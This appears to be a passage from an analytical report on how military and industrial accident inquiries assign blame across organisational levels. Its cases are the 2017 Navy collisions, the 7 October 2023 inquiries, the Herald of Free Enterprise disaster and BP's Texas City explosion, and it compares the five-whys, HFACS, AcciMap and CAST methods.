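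The Fitzgerald's crew had more of what it needed to avoid a collision. The container ship ACX Crystal was on its right, so the Fitzgerald had to give way under the ordinary rules for crossing ships. One radar screen was cluttered, but the operators did not switch to a second radar that showed the traffic. Under the captain's standing orders, the officer in charge of the bridge should have called him at least three more times. Eight minutes before the collision, the Fitzgerald made a ten-degree turn that investigators could not explain. Without that turn, it would have passed about 1,000 yards ahead of the ACX Crystal.

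Even so, the same officer had been up since four the previous morning, apart from about an hour's nap before her watch, and the Navy had no programme for managing fatigue. The safety board could reasonably have given these facts more weight.

| Inquiry | Source of its mandate | Findings about the ships | Findings about higher levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command investigations | The ships' chain of command | Watch teams and captains at fault | None in the published summary |
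| Comprehensive Review | The Navy's second most senior officer | Poor seamanship and teamwork | Headquarters managed readiness and risk badly |
| Strategic Readiness Review | The civilian Navy secretary | Outside its main focus | Navy leaders relaxed standards over years |
| NTSB on the McCain | Federal law | Contributing factors | Probable cause: poor oversight |
| NTSB on the Fitzgerald | Federal law | Probable cause: the bridge team | Contributing factor: poor oversight |

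#### Who lost their posts and who faced charges

The Navy acted before most of these findings were made. Vice Admiral Joseph Aucoin, who commanded the Seventh Fleet, removed the Fitzgerald's captain, Commander Bryce Benson, on 18 August 2017, along with his deputy and the senior enlisted sailor. The Seventh Fleet's announcement cited Benson's "absolute accountability" for safe navigation. The McCain collided three days later, and the Navy then removed Aucoin. His successor removed the task force commander, Rear Admiral Charles Williams, and the squadron commander, Captain Jeffrey Bennett. The Navy removed the McCain's captain and deputy in October. Admiral Scott Swift, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, announced that he would retire early.

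Moran then gave another admiral, Frank Caldwell, separate authority to review discipline. USNI News' *Former Fitzgerald, McCain COs Face Negligent Homicide, Dereliction of Duty Charges* (2018) reported that in January 2018 the Navy announced charges including negligent homicide against both captains. By April 2019 the Navy was preparing to drop all charges against Benson and one of his junior officers and issue letters of censure instead. In USNI News' *Navy Set to Drop All Criminal Charges Against Fitzgerald CO, Junior Officer* (2019), the defence said the Navy had never tested in court its claim that captains were strictly liable.

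### The inquiries into 7 October 2023

Hamas killed about 1,200 people in its attack on Israel and took roughly 250 hostages. The Israeli army investigated its own part in the failure and published findings in early 2025 that admitted serious mistakes. Krämer (2025) reported in *IDF admits grave failures ahead of October 7 Hamas attacks* that the findings renewed calls for a wider political investigation. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff at the time of the attack, resigned, and Eyal Zamir replaced him in March.

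Zamir appointed a committee under a retired general, Sami Turgeman, to review the army's internal inquiries. According to Ynet, an Israeli news site, it spent five months on 25 inquiries and found deep, long-standing structural, cultural and intelligence failures across several branches. Because it was reviewing the army's own inquiries, its mandate, like theirs, stopped at the top of the army. It also judged the inquiries' quality, and Bob reports in *New IDF probe reveals failures in five Oct. 7 investigations* that the army would have to redo five of them.

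On 23 November 2025, Zamir acted on these findings by removing from reserve duty the generals who had headed military intelligence (Aharon Haliva), operations (Oded Basyuk) and the southern command (Yaron Finkelman) on the day of the attack. He reprimanded Shlomi Binder, the serving intelligence chief. He also disciplined the heads of the navy and air force, four other generals and several senior officers, according to Naharnet's *Israeli army sacks several generals over October 7 attack*. The army said the three generals it removed bore personal responsibility, although the committee had described a long-standing failure of the whole system.

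Both statements can be true, but the punishment was weak. All three generals had already resigned from active service (Al-Monitor, 2025), so they lost only their place in the reserves. Critics quoted in Ynet's *Between accountability and absurdity* objected that Zamir had relied on internal interviews rather than an independent inquiry. Some thought his approach suited Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, who presented military lapses as the main cause of the disaster.

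The dispute about a state commission is largely about who may judge ministers. Israel's Supreme Court president appoints such a commission's members, which gives it some independence from the government it investigates. In November 2025 Zamir called for a wider inquiry into every government and defence body involved. The Jerusalem Post quoted Haliva as hoping that a state commission would hear him. The defence minister, Israel Katz, meanwhile ordered his ministry's comptroller to examine the Turgeman report and decide whether the army needed further investigation. In an army statement carried by The Journal, Zamir replied that the army was the only body in the country to have investigated its own failures thoroughly. At the end of November Israel still had no state commission, and no inquiry with comparable standing had ruled on the political leadership.

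### Does the level blamed follow the evidence or the mandate?

If a chief of staff appoints a committee to check army inquiries, it cannot make findings about the cabinet, whatever its members learn. The Comprehensive Review reported that demand for ships exceeded supply, but it left the size and make-up of the fleet for others to study, citing time and security constraints. The Strategic Readiness Review, which answered to a civilian and had no serving admirals on its team, criticised the Navy's leadership more directly.

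The safety board investigated the same Navy with the same powers both times, but it placed the probable cause at the level of the ship in one report and higher in the chain of command in the other. The mandate alone therefore did not determine which level the board blamed, and the evidence also mattered within the limits the mandate set.

Evidence can also lead to a wider mandate. Moran ordered a broader review partly because a run of four accidents was hard to explain by the failings of four crews. But whoever has the power to widen the mandate must be willing to use it. The people with most to lose from an inquiry into higher levels are often the ones who would have to authorise it, as Israeli ministers were in 1973 and again in 2025.

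The Agranat Commission did consider whether ministers were at fault, so its mandate did not entirely prevent it from blaming them. It cleared Dayan under a standard that let a minister trust his advisers. Under a stricter standard, the same testimony could have counted against him. When a military inquiry blames no one above a certain level, its members may have lacked the power to go higher, or they may have expected less of the people there.

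### Strict accountability, for and against

Admiral John Richardson, who headed the US Navy at the time of the collisions, defended strict accountability. He said that nothing had been outside the control of the captains and their crews, and told Congress that the captains "had complete ownership" of the causes, according to ProPublica.

The doctrine has practical benefits. A captain who knows he will answer for everything has a strong motive to check things himself, including whether the borrowed sailors on his bridge can work the controls. He can't plead ignorance of a danger he should have looked for. The doctrine also lets a navy act quickly to protect the next crew, because a commander can remove a subordinate he has lost confidence in without first proving what caused the accident. Aucoin removed Benson two months after the collision, while the safety board took three years to report.

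Richardson's claim only partly explains the collisions. It fits much of what happened on the Fitzgerald, where the crew ignored information and orders it already had, but it does not fit the McCain, whose captain had neither designed the touch screen nor written the Navy's training courses. One contributor to the USNI Blog, a naval discussion site, accepted that "Command is Command" but pointed out that the probable cause identified by the safety board began well beyond the ship.

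The doctrine is also unfair when it holds commanders responsible for problems they lack the authority to fix. ProPublica's *Blame Over Justice* reports that Aucoin spent two years asking for more sailors and a slower pace of missions, without success, before he lost his post. Removing him may still have been right, since he kept sending out ships that were not ready, but it did not identify the people who had refused his requests.

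Another objection is that senior officers tend to be treated less strictly. A separate post on the USNI Blog argues that the Navy is good at holding commanders responsible only up to the middle ranks. This is too strong a claim about dismissals, since two admirals lost their positions. It is much closer to the truth for criminal charges, which the Navy brought against officers of the ships but not against their superiors ashore.

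The doctrine was weakest when applied to criminal cases. Absolute responsibility for a ship is a sensible condition of commanding it, but a homicide charge requires proof about a particular person's conduct. The Medina papers had already made this distinction for war crimes.

Removing a captain is easier to justify if the inquiry doesn't end there. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Releases High-Level Readiness Review* quotes the Strategic Readiness Review as calling individual accountability on its own "insufficient and hollow". The review asked for institutional accountability as well. Taken literally, the doctrine already requires this, because the officers who approved one plan after another to postpone the ships' training had commanders too, and those commanders were just as responsible for what their staffs did or failed to do.

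## How do industrial methods trace an accident from the operator to the boardroom?

Command doctrine settles who must answer at each rank, but it does not give investigators a procedure for finding out what each rank contributed. Engineers and psychologists who study industrial accidents have developed several such procedures, including the well-known methods of root-cause analysis by repeated "why" questions, HFACS, AcciMap and CAST. The Herald of Free Enterprise disaster is a good case for comparing these four, because analysts can start from the same findings by Mr Justice Sheen and still trace the accident to different levels of the ferry company, or outside it.

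### Asking why

The simplest procedure is to ask why the accident happened, then ask why about each answer until the answer is something the organisation can change. The investigator calls this the root cause. Toyota made the technique famous as the "five whys", although the number of questions can vary.

The obvious chain for the Herald follows the doors:

1. Why did the ship capsize? Water poured onto the vehicle deck through the open bow doors.
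2. Why were the doors open? The man who should have closed them was asleep.
3. Why did nobody notice? The loading officer had already left for the bridge.
4. Why had he left? The company wanted an officer on the bridge before sailing, and wanted the ship away on time.
5. Why the hurry? Tight schedules at Dover made ships late into Zeebrugge, and the manager there was trying to win the time back.

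This chain ends with senior management and suggests a looser timetable, or an extra officer. A second chain starts from the same flood but follows the position of the bow:

1. Why did water reach the doorway? The bow was low, and the ship was moving fast enough to push a wave over it.
2. Why was the bow low? The crew had filled the forward ballast tanks to load at Zeebrugge's ramp, and had not yet emptied them.
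3. Why not? The tanks had no connection to the ship's high-capacity pumps, and pumping took about half the length of a normal crossing.
4. Why had nobody improved the pumps? A chief engineer had asked for better ones, but a director thought he was exaggerating.
5. Why did the ship need them? The shipyard had built it for Calais, where the ramps fitted, and the company had moved it to Zeebrugge without working out what the change required.

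This trace ends at the board, and the remedy is to review a ship's equipment and orders before moving it to a new route. Rasmussen and Svedung (2000), in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, took the details about pumps and ballast from Sheen's report. They also note that deck officers told the court they kept their speed down when leaving Zeebrugge with a low bow. On the day of the accident, Captain Lewry accelerated to 18 knots, and later tests with models and a sister ship showed how large a bow wave this raised.

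Both chains are sound. If the doors had been shut, the low bow would have done no harm, and if the bow had been higher or the ship slower, the open doors might not have let in enough water to capsize it. An investigator who follows only one chain can get every link right and still miss the causes in the other. The procedure has no rule for choosing which answer to pursue when a question has two, or for deciding when to stop, so the stopping rule has to come from outside the procedure.

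The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen raised a more basic objection in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He argued that if a safety measure had removed the root cause, another cause would very likely have triggered the accident at another time. This is convincing about the sleeping crewman, Mark Stanley. The same thing had apparently happened on a sister ship, so replacing him with a more reliable man would have left the company exposed to the same failure by someone else. The argument is much weaker about the indicator lights that managers refused to fit, because a light would have warned the master no matter who was asleep or why.

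Rasmussen had a partial answer to this. His group often found that people adapted to a safety improvement in ways that cancelled it out. With a light on the bridge, loading officers might have stopped looking at the doors, leaving safety dependent on the light alone. That risk hardly justifies doing without a light, but it is a reason to maintain the light and keep the check.

### Sorting causes into levels with HFACS

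The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, or HFACS, comes from American naval aviation. The psychologists Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell developed it for the US Navy and Marine Corps, using James Reason's distinction between active failures and latent conditions. They wanted to solve a problem with records. When a part breaks, investigators can examine the wreckage and enter measurements in a well-organised database, and over forty years accidents from mechanical failure alone had become much rarer. Accidents involving human error had declined far more slowly, and the databases described those errors in vague and inconsistent terms. Wiegmann and Shappell (2001), in *A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*, set out four levels:

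- **Unsafe acts** by operators are either errors or violations. A decision error is a deliberate plan that turns out to be wrong, a skill-based error is a slip in a practised routine, and a perceptual error is a misjudgement based on poor sensory information. Violations are routine if supervisors tolerate them and exceptional if they don't.
- **Preconditions for unsafe acts** include the operator's mental or physiological state and physical or mental limitations. They also include poor coordination within the crew, which HFACS calls "crew resource mismanagement", and turning up unfit for duty.
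- **Unsafe supervision** covers inadequate supervision, planning inappropriate operations, failing to correct a known problem, and violations by supervisors themselves.
- **Organisational influences** are resource management, organisational climate and organisational process.

Wiegmann and Shappell tried the system on American commercial aviation accidents from 1990 to 1996 and reported that it accommodated every human cause in the records. This shows that the categories are broad enough, but not that two analysts would choose the same category for a given cause.

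The U.S. Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022) revises the 2001 scheme, covers every occupation in the department, and changes how operators' rule-breaking is classified. What Wiegmann and Shappell called violations are now "known deviations". An investigator who finds one must choose one of three codes: a work-around, a routine deviation that the unit accepts (labelled normalisation of deviance), or an extreme lack of discipline. A person who took a shortcut because the tools were missing therefore gets a different code from one who simply ignored the rules.

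Version 8.0 also moved two codes, misreading an instrument and misjudging a changing environment, from preconditions to operator errors. The total number of operator errors could therefore rise after the change even if operators behaved no differently.

The department tells investigators to establish all the causes by mapping cause and effect, then work out how the causes relate, then assign codes, and finally write a statement of the evidence for each code. If they struggle to write the statement, the code is probably wrong. This order makes it harder to pick a category first and look for facts to fit it. But the department also tells investigators that every unsafe act will include at least one individual precondition. For Stanley, an investigator might well enter fatigue, and would then need evidence that he was unusually tired and had not just lain down between jobs.

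The table below codes the main Herald findings with the 2001 categories. The last column gives a coding that another analyst could defend.

| Finding | HFACS level and category | Defensible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Stanley sleeps through the call and does not close the doors | Unsafe act: skill-based error | Precondition: adverse mental state, if he was exhausted |
| Sabel, the loading officer, leaves before the doors close | Unsafe act: routine violation | Unsafe act: decision error; or inadequate supervision of Stanley |
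| Sabel takes over loading, and the second officer assumes his own responsibility has ended | Precondition: crew resource mismanagement | Unsafe supervision: inadequate supervision |
| Ayling, the bosun, sees nobody at the doors and leaves | Precondition: crew resource mismanagement | No code, because the task was not his |
| Lewry takes silence to mean that the ship is ready | Unsafe act: decision error | Organisational process, because he followed standing orders |
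| Lewry accelerates with the bow low | Unsafe act: decision error | Unsafe act: exceptional violation, if the usual practice counts as a rule |
| Managers do not warn masters about earlier sailings with open doors | Unsafe supervision: failure to correct a known problem | Organisational process |
| Managers refuse indicator lights | Organisational influence: resource management | Unsafe supervision: failure to correct a known problem |
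| The operations manager presses officers to leave early | Organisational influence: organisational process | Unsafe supervision: planned inappropriate operations |
| The company runs the longer Zeebrugge route with fewer deck officers, and orders written for Calais | Unsafe supervision: planned inappropriate operations | Organisational influence: resource management |
| Directors never ask what orders safety requires | Organisational influence: organisational climate | Organisational process |
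| Zeebrugge's ramp does not fit the ship | No category | None |

The coding of Sabel depends on how the analyst interprets his conduct and his role. Officers regularly ignored the instruction to make sure that the doors were secure, which fits a routine violation. But if Sabel believed that having a man at the controls was enough to comply, he did not knowingly deviate from the instruction, and an analyst using version 8.0 would have to code an error. An analyst could also treat him as Stanley's supervisor rather than as an operator, which would move the finding up two levels.

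Rasmussen would have distrusted the violation code. He pointed out that people almost never follow rules exactly, which is why civil servants can strike by "working-according-to-rules". After an accident, an investigator can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule by doing what everybody did. Violations can still be harmful, but an analyst should compare Sabel with the other loading officers before treating his conduct as the explanation.

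HFACS makes an analyst look beyond the crew, because filling in only the first level visibly leaves the other three empty. It also lets a safety office compare hundreds of accidents, which a detailed study of a single ferry accident can't do. But *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) Applications in Transportation Human Factors* (Lv, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a review of fifteen years of its use, lists several persistent weaknesses. Factors can overlap between levels, which makes coding less consistent. The system does not measure how much each factor contributed, so four codes for the crew and one for the directors don't make the crew four times as responsible. Many analysts also pay little attention to influences outside the organisation, although some have added a level for regulators.

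The ramp is such an influence, because it belonged to a port, and the classic version of HFACS ends with the company.

### Mapping decisions up to government with AcciMap

Rasmussen responded to this limit by treating safety as a control problem that runs through the whole of society. At the top, a government passes laws. Regulators and industry associations turn the laws into rules, companies turn the rules into policies, managers turn the policies into plans, and staff carry out the plans on a physical process that can hurt people. Information should also flow upwards, through logs, incident reports and safety reviews, so that people at each level know what is happening below them. Rasmussen complained that researchers usually studied one level at a time, with lawyers looking at legislation and engineers at machinery, and that few people studied the connections between levels.

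An AcciMap is a diagram that links an accident to the decisions that contributed to it. It has six rows: government; regulators and associations; local government and company management; technical and operational management; physical events and the actions of people at the scene; and equipment and surroundings. The analyst draws the sequence of events near the bottom, then adds the decisions that shaped it, with arrows running down from each decision to its effects.

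Rasmussen and Svedung demonstrate this with an oil spill in southern Sweden. On 18 January 1994, a lorry and trailer carrying 30 tons of fuel oil came upon another lorry blocking a narrow, snowy road. The trailer slid into the ditch and hit a boulder, which cracked its tank, and oil ran towards a stream that supplied water to a municipality of 28,000 people. The AcciMap includes road budgets, regional plans, tank design rules and national transport policy among the influences on the accident, whereas a chain of "why" questions could easily stop at the driver, who was going too fast for the conditions. The county had identified the risk on this road before the accident and called for prompt action.

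Rasmussen and Svedung include on an AcciMap everyone who could have changed the course of events by deciding differently, even if they broke no rule. They say that the method aims at better systems, "not at allocation of responsibility", and that something belongs on the map if changing it could improve safety, which they distinguish from a truthful representation of the facts. This is reasonable for a design tool, but it makes an AcciMap poor evidence against anyone on it, because a planner who set a lawful road budget appears in the same kind of box as an official who ignored a warning.

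A special symbol in the diagram marks a precondition that the analyst has chosen not to investigate further, so a reader can see where the analysis stopped.

#### How work drifts towards an accident

The map is based on Rasmussen's theory of why so many sensible decisions add up to a disaster. He imagines a workplace as a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the company goes bankrupt; beyond the second, the staff have too much work; and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe. Managers push activity away from bankruptcy by demanding efficiency, and workers move away from overload by finding easier ways to do things. Both pressures tend to push work towards the safety boundary. As people keep trying small variations in how they work, the whole operation drifts towards that boundary without anyone intending it.

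Backup defences can hide the drift, because nobody notices the loss of one layer while another still holds. Each person's distance from the boundary then depends on what other people have done to the remaining layers. Safety campaigns push against the drift, but Rasmussen thought they worked only while they kept up the pressure. He preferred to make the boundary visible to the people near it and give them practice in dealing with it.

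Several parts of the Herald case fit this well. Officers often called the crew to stations before loading had finished because that got the ship out sooner. Checking for a man at the controls was quicker than watching the doors close, and treating silence as readiness saved the master from collecting reports. The indicator light that one captain asked for would, in effect, have made the boundary visible.

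Rasmussen himself analysed the Zeebrugge ferry disaster in a 1997 article, using a causal tree in which decisions about vessel design, harbour design, cargo, passengers, scheduling and operation together lead to the capsizing. The shipyard had added equipment, hauliers overloaded their lorries, and the company carried too many passengers, all of which affected stability. Operations managers moved the ship to Zeebrugge and pressed crews for time. Rasmussen concluded that each of these people was trying to be cost-effective locally, and that none could see from their own position how the decisions combined.

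This conclusion is right about the hauliers and the shipyard, but it is too generous to the managers ashore. Rasmussen and Svedung later made an AcciMap of the disaster and attached 18 notes from Sheen's report. Four concern written warnings to management about ballast pumps, excess passengers, indicator lights and the difficulty of reading how deep the ship lay in the water. Captains had reported between 40 and 250 passengers too many. One captain asked what the company would do to protect his career, since he was the one who faced the fine. Management had much of this information in writing, but nobody put it together, and in some cases nobody took it seriously.

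The overloading also shows why an analyst needs to check each arrow. Sheen found that the Herald was probably significantly overloaded, but did not think this caused the disaster. Rasmussen's tree shows the overloading as a contribution to "impaired stability".

None of the 18 notes describes a decision by a government department or a regulator, so the top row may stay empty even when a method includes it. Sheen was investigating a ship and its company, so Rasmussen turned to other evidence for the levels above, including the investigation of the Estonia, a similar type of ferry that capsized in the Baltic in 1994. He described an industry in which a depressed market in the 1980s had weakened insurers and national administrations, and shipowners had influence over the private societies that certify ships. These conditions may well explain why ferries like the Herald could operate as they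 did, but an investigator would need separate evidence that they affected this ship.

### Explaining one manager's decision with CAST

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also treats safety as a problem of control. In her method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), an analyst first draws the hierarchy of people and organisations that were supposed to control a hazard, including the instructions passed down and the reports passed back up. The analyst then establishes what each was responsible for, what they did or failed to do that was unsafe, what circumstances they were working in, and what they wrongly believed about the process they were controlling. Leveson calls such a false belief a flaw in the process model. A manager with a false picture of a ship can make mistakes in much the same way that a thermostat with a faulty sensor heats a room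 that is already hot.

A director of Townsend Car Ferries, whom Rasmussen and Svedung call "Mr D.", is a good case to study because Sheen's report records some of his reasoning.

As a director, he shared responsibility for managing the ships safely. Here, that meant making sure that someone had checked each ship's stability in the condition it sailed in, and that warnings from the crews got an answer.

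A captain wrote that a ship on the Zeebrugge route might be 400 tons overloaded, with its bow 1.4 metres deeper in the water than its stern. He could not tell how this would affect the ship's stability if it were damaged. The director did not stop the ships from sailing bow-down or find out whether it was safe. He also dismissed the chief engineer's request for better pumps, which would have let crews raise the bow sooner.

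The circumstances make this easier to understand. The captain had put his warning mildly, as something he felt he should mention "for good order", and it was one of many complaints made while the ships kept completing their crossings. Another captain wrote repeatedly that the Herald needed more permanent staff, after 30 deck officers had served on it in little more than three months and the sailing schedule had changed seven times. Responsibilities within the company were unclear, and Mr D. said he preferred to let roles evolve rather than define them.

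The director misunderstood the process in at least two ways. He appeared to think that the Herald's designers had meant it to sail with its bow down, although he had no stability information for the ship in that position. He also believed that a seriously worried captain would have "come in and banged my desk" and refused to sail. As long as captains kept sailing, he could treat their letters as grumbling. He assumed a ship was safe if nobody refused to sail it, the same mistake Lewry made about reports from his crew.

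An analyst using HFACS might code all this as "failure to correct a known problem", which is accurate but gives the company no remedy. The CAST account suggests specific controls. The company could have required a named manager to answer every safety letter with a decision and a reason. The naval architect on the board could have calculated the ship's stability at the trim it used in Zeebrugge. The captains also needed the authority to refuse to sail, so that they didn't have to stage a confrontation in an office. Telling the director to take safety more seriously would have helped much less, because he seems to have thought he already knew when a problem was serious.

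An analyst would ask the same questions about the other levels, such as what the Department of Transport's inspectors knew about ferries sailing with fictitious depth readings in their logs. Lewry told the court that nobody regularly took real readings. If the inspectors thought the logs were accurate, their view of the fleet was as faulty as the director's.

CAST depends heavily on evidence of what people believed, some of which is weak. Mr D. explained his reasoning after nearly two hundred people had died, when he had a strong motive to say that the warnings had not seemed urgent. Letters written before the accident are more reliable than recollections, so an analyst should look for documents that support the stated belief. The captain's mild wording partly supports the director's account.

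Explaining a decision also risks excusing it. Leveson wants to learn why an act made sense to the person at the time, but almost any decision can make sense to somebody who has failed to ask the right question. The director lacked information about the ship's stability, but he could have asked for it, and a captain had just told him that it was missing. CAST does not determine whether his failure to ask was blameworthy. Dennis Thompson's test of responsibility depends on what the person knew, what they could have found out, and what else they could have done. CAST produces evidence on all three, which a chain of "why" questions or a page of codes usually does not.

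### How the methods compare

An investigator can use one of the four methods to check another. Repeated "why" questions are quick, and are enough for a small failure with a single obvious chain of causes. A safety office with hundreds of accidents to compare needs something like HFACS. AcciMap is better at finding people an inquiry might otherwise overlook, and CAST is better at explaining what they did.

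| Method | What it treats as a cause | How high it can reach | Evidence it needs | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated "why" questions | An event or omission without which the next step would not have happened | Any level, but only along the chain the investigator follows | A reliable sequence of events and a supported answer to each question | A recommendation to remove the root cause; in practice a finding of responsibility if the last answer is a person |
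| HFACS | An act, condition or decision that fits one of its categories | The top of the organisation; regulators only in adapted versions | A completed investigation, with evidence for each code | Codes for recommendations and statistics; a violation code comes close to a finding of responsibility |
| AcciMap | Any decision that shaped the conditions for the accident, including lawful and ordinary ones | Government | Records and interviews from every level on the map | Recommendations only, by design |
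| CAST | Missing or inadequate control, including false beliefs and poor feedback | Government, if the analyst includes it in the hierarchy | What each decision-maker was told, believed and was able to do | Recommendations, plus evidence that someone else can use to judge responsibility |

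## Why do investigations of the same accident blame different levels?

Analysts who apply different methods to the Herald of Free Enterprise ferry disaster all rely on one judge's findings of fact. By contrast, after the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City oil refinery, four teams reviewed the evidence separately and placed the main fault at levels ranging from the control room to the boardroom.

### The explosion

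At 1:20 p.m. on 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at the refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), an independent federal agency, later reconstructed the events. That morning, operators were restarting a unit that makes components for petrol. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without draining any, although the written procedure required them to send liquid on to storage. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid stood at 158 feet, but the control system showed 7.9 feet and falling. A separate high-level alarm did not sound.

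The tower overflowed, relief valves opened for six minutes, and liquid shot out of a 113-foot vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. The liquid formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All 15 people killed were contractors working in or near temporary trailers. BP had placed the nearest trailer 121 feet from the drum at the foot of the stack.

### Four inquiries into one company

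BP immediately set up its own investigation, which published an interim *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* (2005) within eight weeks. The investigators, who were BP executives and refining and safety experts, concluded that personnel failures before and during the start-up had led to the explosion, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP blames personnel mistakes for refinery explosion* (2005). In their final report that December, they also identified underlying "system" causes, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (2006). But they still counted the staff's failure to follow procedures among the critical factors, the trade magazine EHS Today (2005) reported.

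The second inquiry came about because the CSB, worried by further accidents at the refinery, urged BP in August 2005 to commission an independent review of its safety culture. BP appointed the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel after its chairman, the former secretary of state James Baker. Its charter required it to assess corporate oversight of safety at all five of BP's US refineries. The panel was also required not to "affix blame or apportion responsibility for any past event" and to leave the causes of the explosion to the CSB.

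The panel concentrated on process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases rather than the slips and falls that injure one worker at a time. It found that BP's leaders had not made process safety a core value and had taken a falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that the refineries were safe. It also found that BP had not shown that it held executives or line managers accountable for process safety.

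The CSB completed its own investigation in March 2007, after 370 interviews and a review of more than 30,000 documents. It examined the refinery, BP's global management in London, and OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator. It attributed the disaster to failings "at all levels of the BP Corporation" and criticised the board of directors for poor oversight. It also found that OSHA had inspected the refinery mainly after deaths and had not prioritised planned inspections that might have revealed the danger of a major accident.

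The fourth inquiry, and the second by BP itself, was the Management Accountability Project, a review that a team of company executives and lawyers finished in February 2007. According to EHS Today's *BP Report* (2007), the team sorted managers into four tiers of accountability. The top tier held Mike Hoffman and Pat Gower, vice presidents responsible for refining; Don Parus, the refinery manager; and Willie Willis, who managed the unit that exploded. The team recommended that BP dismiss all four. It put John Manzoni, the chief executive of refining and marketing, in the second tier and did not recommend dismissing him. The public learned of these findings only because a Texas judge ruled that the review was not confidential.

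| Inquiry | Mandate | Levels criticised | Cost cuts | People named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP accident investigation | Explain the accident | Refinery staff, with underlying system causes in the final report | Not a root cause | Six workers lost their jobs |
| Baker panel | Assess safety culture and oversight at five refineries, without blame | Refinery management up to the board | Not enough evidence that BP withheld money on purpose | None |
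| CSB | Find the causes and recommend changes | Refinery staff up to the board, and the regulator | An organisational cause | Identified by post |
| BP accountability review | Judge managers | Unit manager up to the head of refining and marketing | Commercial matters came before process safety for Manzoni | Four managers, then Manzoni |

The Baker panel and the CSB disagreed less about money than the table suggests. The Baker panel said it lacked the information to conclude whether BP had ever intentionally withheld resources for cost reasons. The CSB found that cost cutting had impaired safety, which can happen without any such intention. Cutting a training budget leaves operators knowing less, even if the manager who cuts it sincerely believes the remaining staff will cope.

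The CSB and BP's accident investigators genuinely disagreed about the role of budget decisions. The CSB linked specific savings to conditions on the day of the accident. The refinery's central training department had shrunk from 28 people to eight, and operators had no simulators for practising a difficult start-up. A staffing study had recommended a second person at the control board for every start-up of this unit, but nobody assigned one. In 2002 BP's engineers had proposed connecting the vent stack to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option. According to EHS Today, BP's spokesman replied that the company's own investigators had not identified budget decisions as root causes. He restated their conclusion but did not rebut the CSB's evidence.

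### Do analysts simply disagree?

Perhaps two competent people will often assign the same cause to different levels. Researchers have tested this by asking many analysts to classify the same list of causes with HFACS, a four-level scheme that runs from unsafe acts to organisational influences.

*Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, 2013) reports the largest test. In it, 125 safety professionals, all with two days of training, coded 95 statements from real accident reports. Ergai chose five statements for each of the scheme's 19 categories. On average, pairs of coders chose the same level for 85 per cent of the statements and the same category for 69 per cent.

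Percentages like these are flattering, because people who guess will sometimes agree. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of zero means that the coders agreed no more often than guessers would, and a kappa of one means that they always agreed. In Ergai's test, 25 statements belonged to unsafe acts, 35 to preconditions, 20 to supervision and 15 to organisational influences. Coders who assigned levels at random in those proportions would agree about 27 per cent of the time. Subtracting 0.27 from the observed 0.85 and dividing by the remaining 0.73 gives a kappa of 0.79, which matches Ergai's result. For categories it was 0.67. (Ergai used Fleiss' version of kappa, which allows for more than two coders.)

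| HFACS level | Kappa for the level | Least reliable category in it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | 0.82 | Decision error, 0.46 |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | 0.80 | Adverse physiological state, 0.63 |
| Unsafe supervision | 0.73 | Planned inappropriate operations, 0.49 |
| Organisational influences | 0.80 | Resource management, 0.62 |

Supervision was the hardest level for coders to recognise. That matters for assigning responsibility because supervisors stand between the people who do the work and the people who set its conditions, so a coder can plausibly attribute a supervisor's lapse to either group. Of the coders, 40 per cent classified one statement as an operator's decision error and 22 per cent as a supervisor's violation.

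Ergai's results probably overstate how well investigators would agree in practice. The coders received causes that someone else had already identified, whereas a real investigator first has to decide what counts as a cause. Scott Shappell, who helped to invent HFACS, was one of Ergai's advisers, and HFACS Inc. trained the coders, although its instructors had no part in writing the survey. Earlier tests by outsiders found less agreement. Ergai describes a 2011 study by Olsen in which staff from Australian military air traffic control taught themselves the scheme from a workbook. Four controllers agreed on the level 65 per cent of the time, and three human-factors specialists agreed 56 per cent of the time. Both groups agreed on the category little more than a third of the time.

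The analyst's own position may matter too. *Development of effective human factors interventions for aviation safety management* (2023) describes a survey of pilots at one large international airline, with 144 valid responses. Pilots with at least 10,000 flying hours were more inclined than less experienced pilots to attribute failures to the higher levels. They may have seen more of how an airline works or felt safer criticising its managers. This evidence is at most suggestive, because the study measured differences between groups rather than agreement between individuals, and its volunteers came from union membership lists.

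A much larger study, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Evaluation of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (2010), analysed 2,025 aviation accidents to see whether factors at one level of HFACS predicted factors at another. Inadequate supervision, for example, predicted nearly every kind of precondition for an unsafe act. The results show which factors investigators record together, but not whether a second team would have recorded the same ones. The bureau also warned that its data could not establish cause.

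Inconsistent coding could therefore explain why one inquiry blames a shift supervisor and another blames an operator. It is a poor explanation of Texas City, because the CSB counted the budget cut as a cause and BP's investigators did not, so they were not just putting the same cause in different categories.

### Methods find what they look for

Investigation manuals describe what kinds of things cause accidents. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight such manuals and their assumptions. All eight treated accidents as the result of several converging chains of cause and effect, and most of the factors they considered fell under people, technology, organisation and information. Lundberg and colleagues concluded that investigators find the sorts of causes that their model of accidents contains, and that those causes then become the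 list of things to fix.

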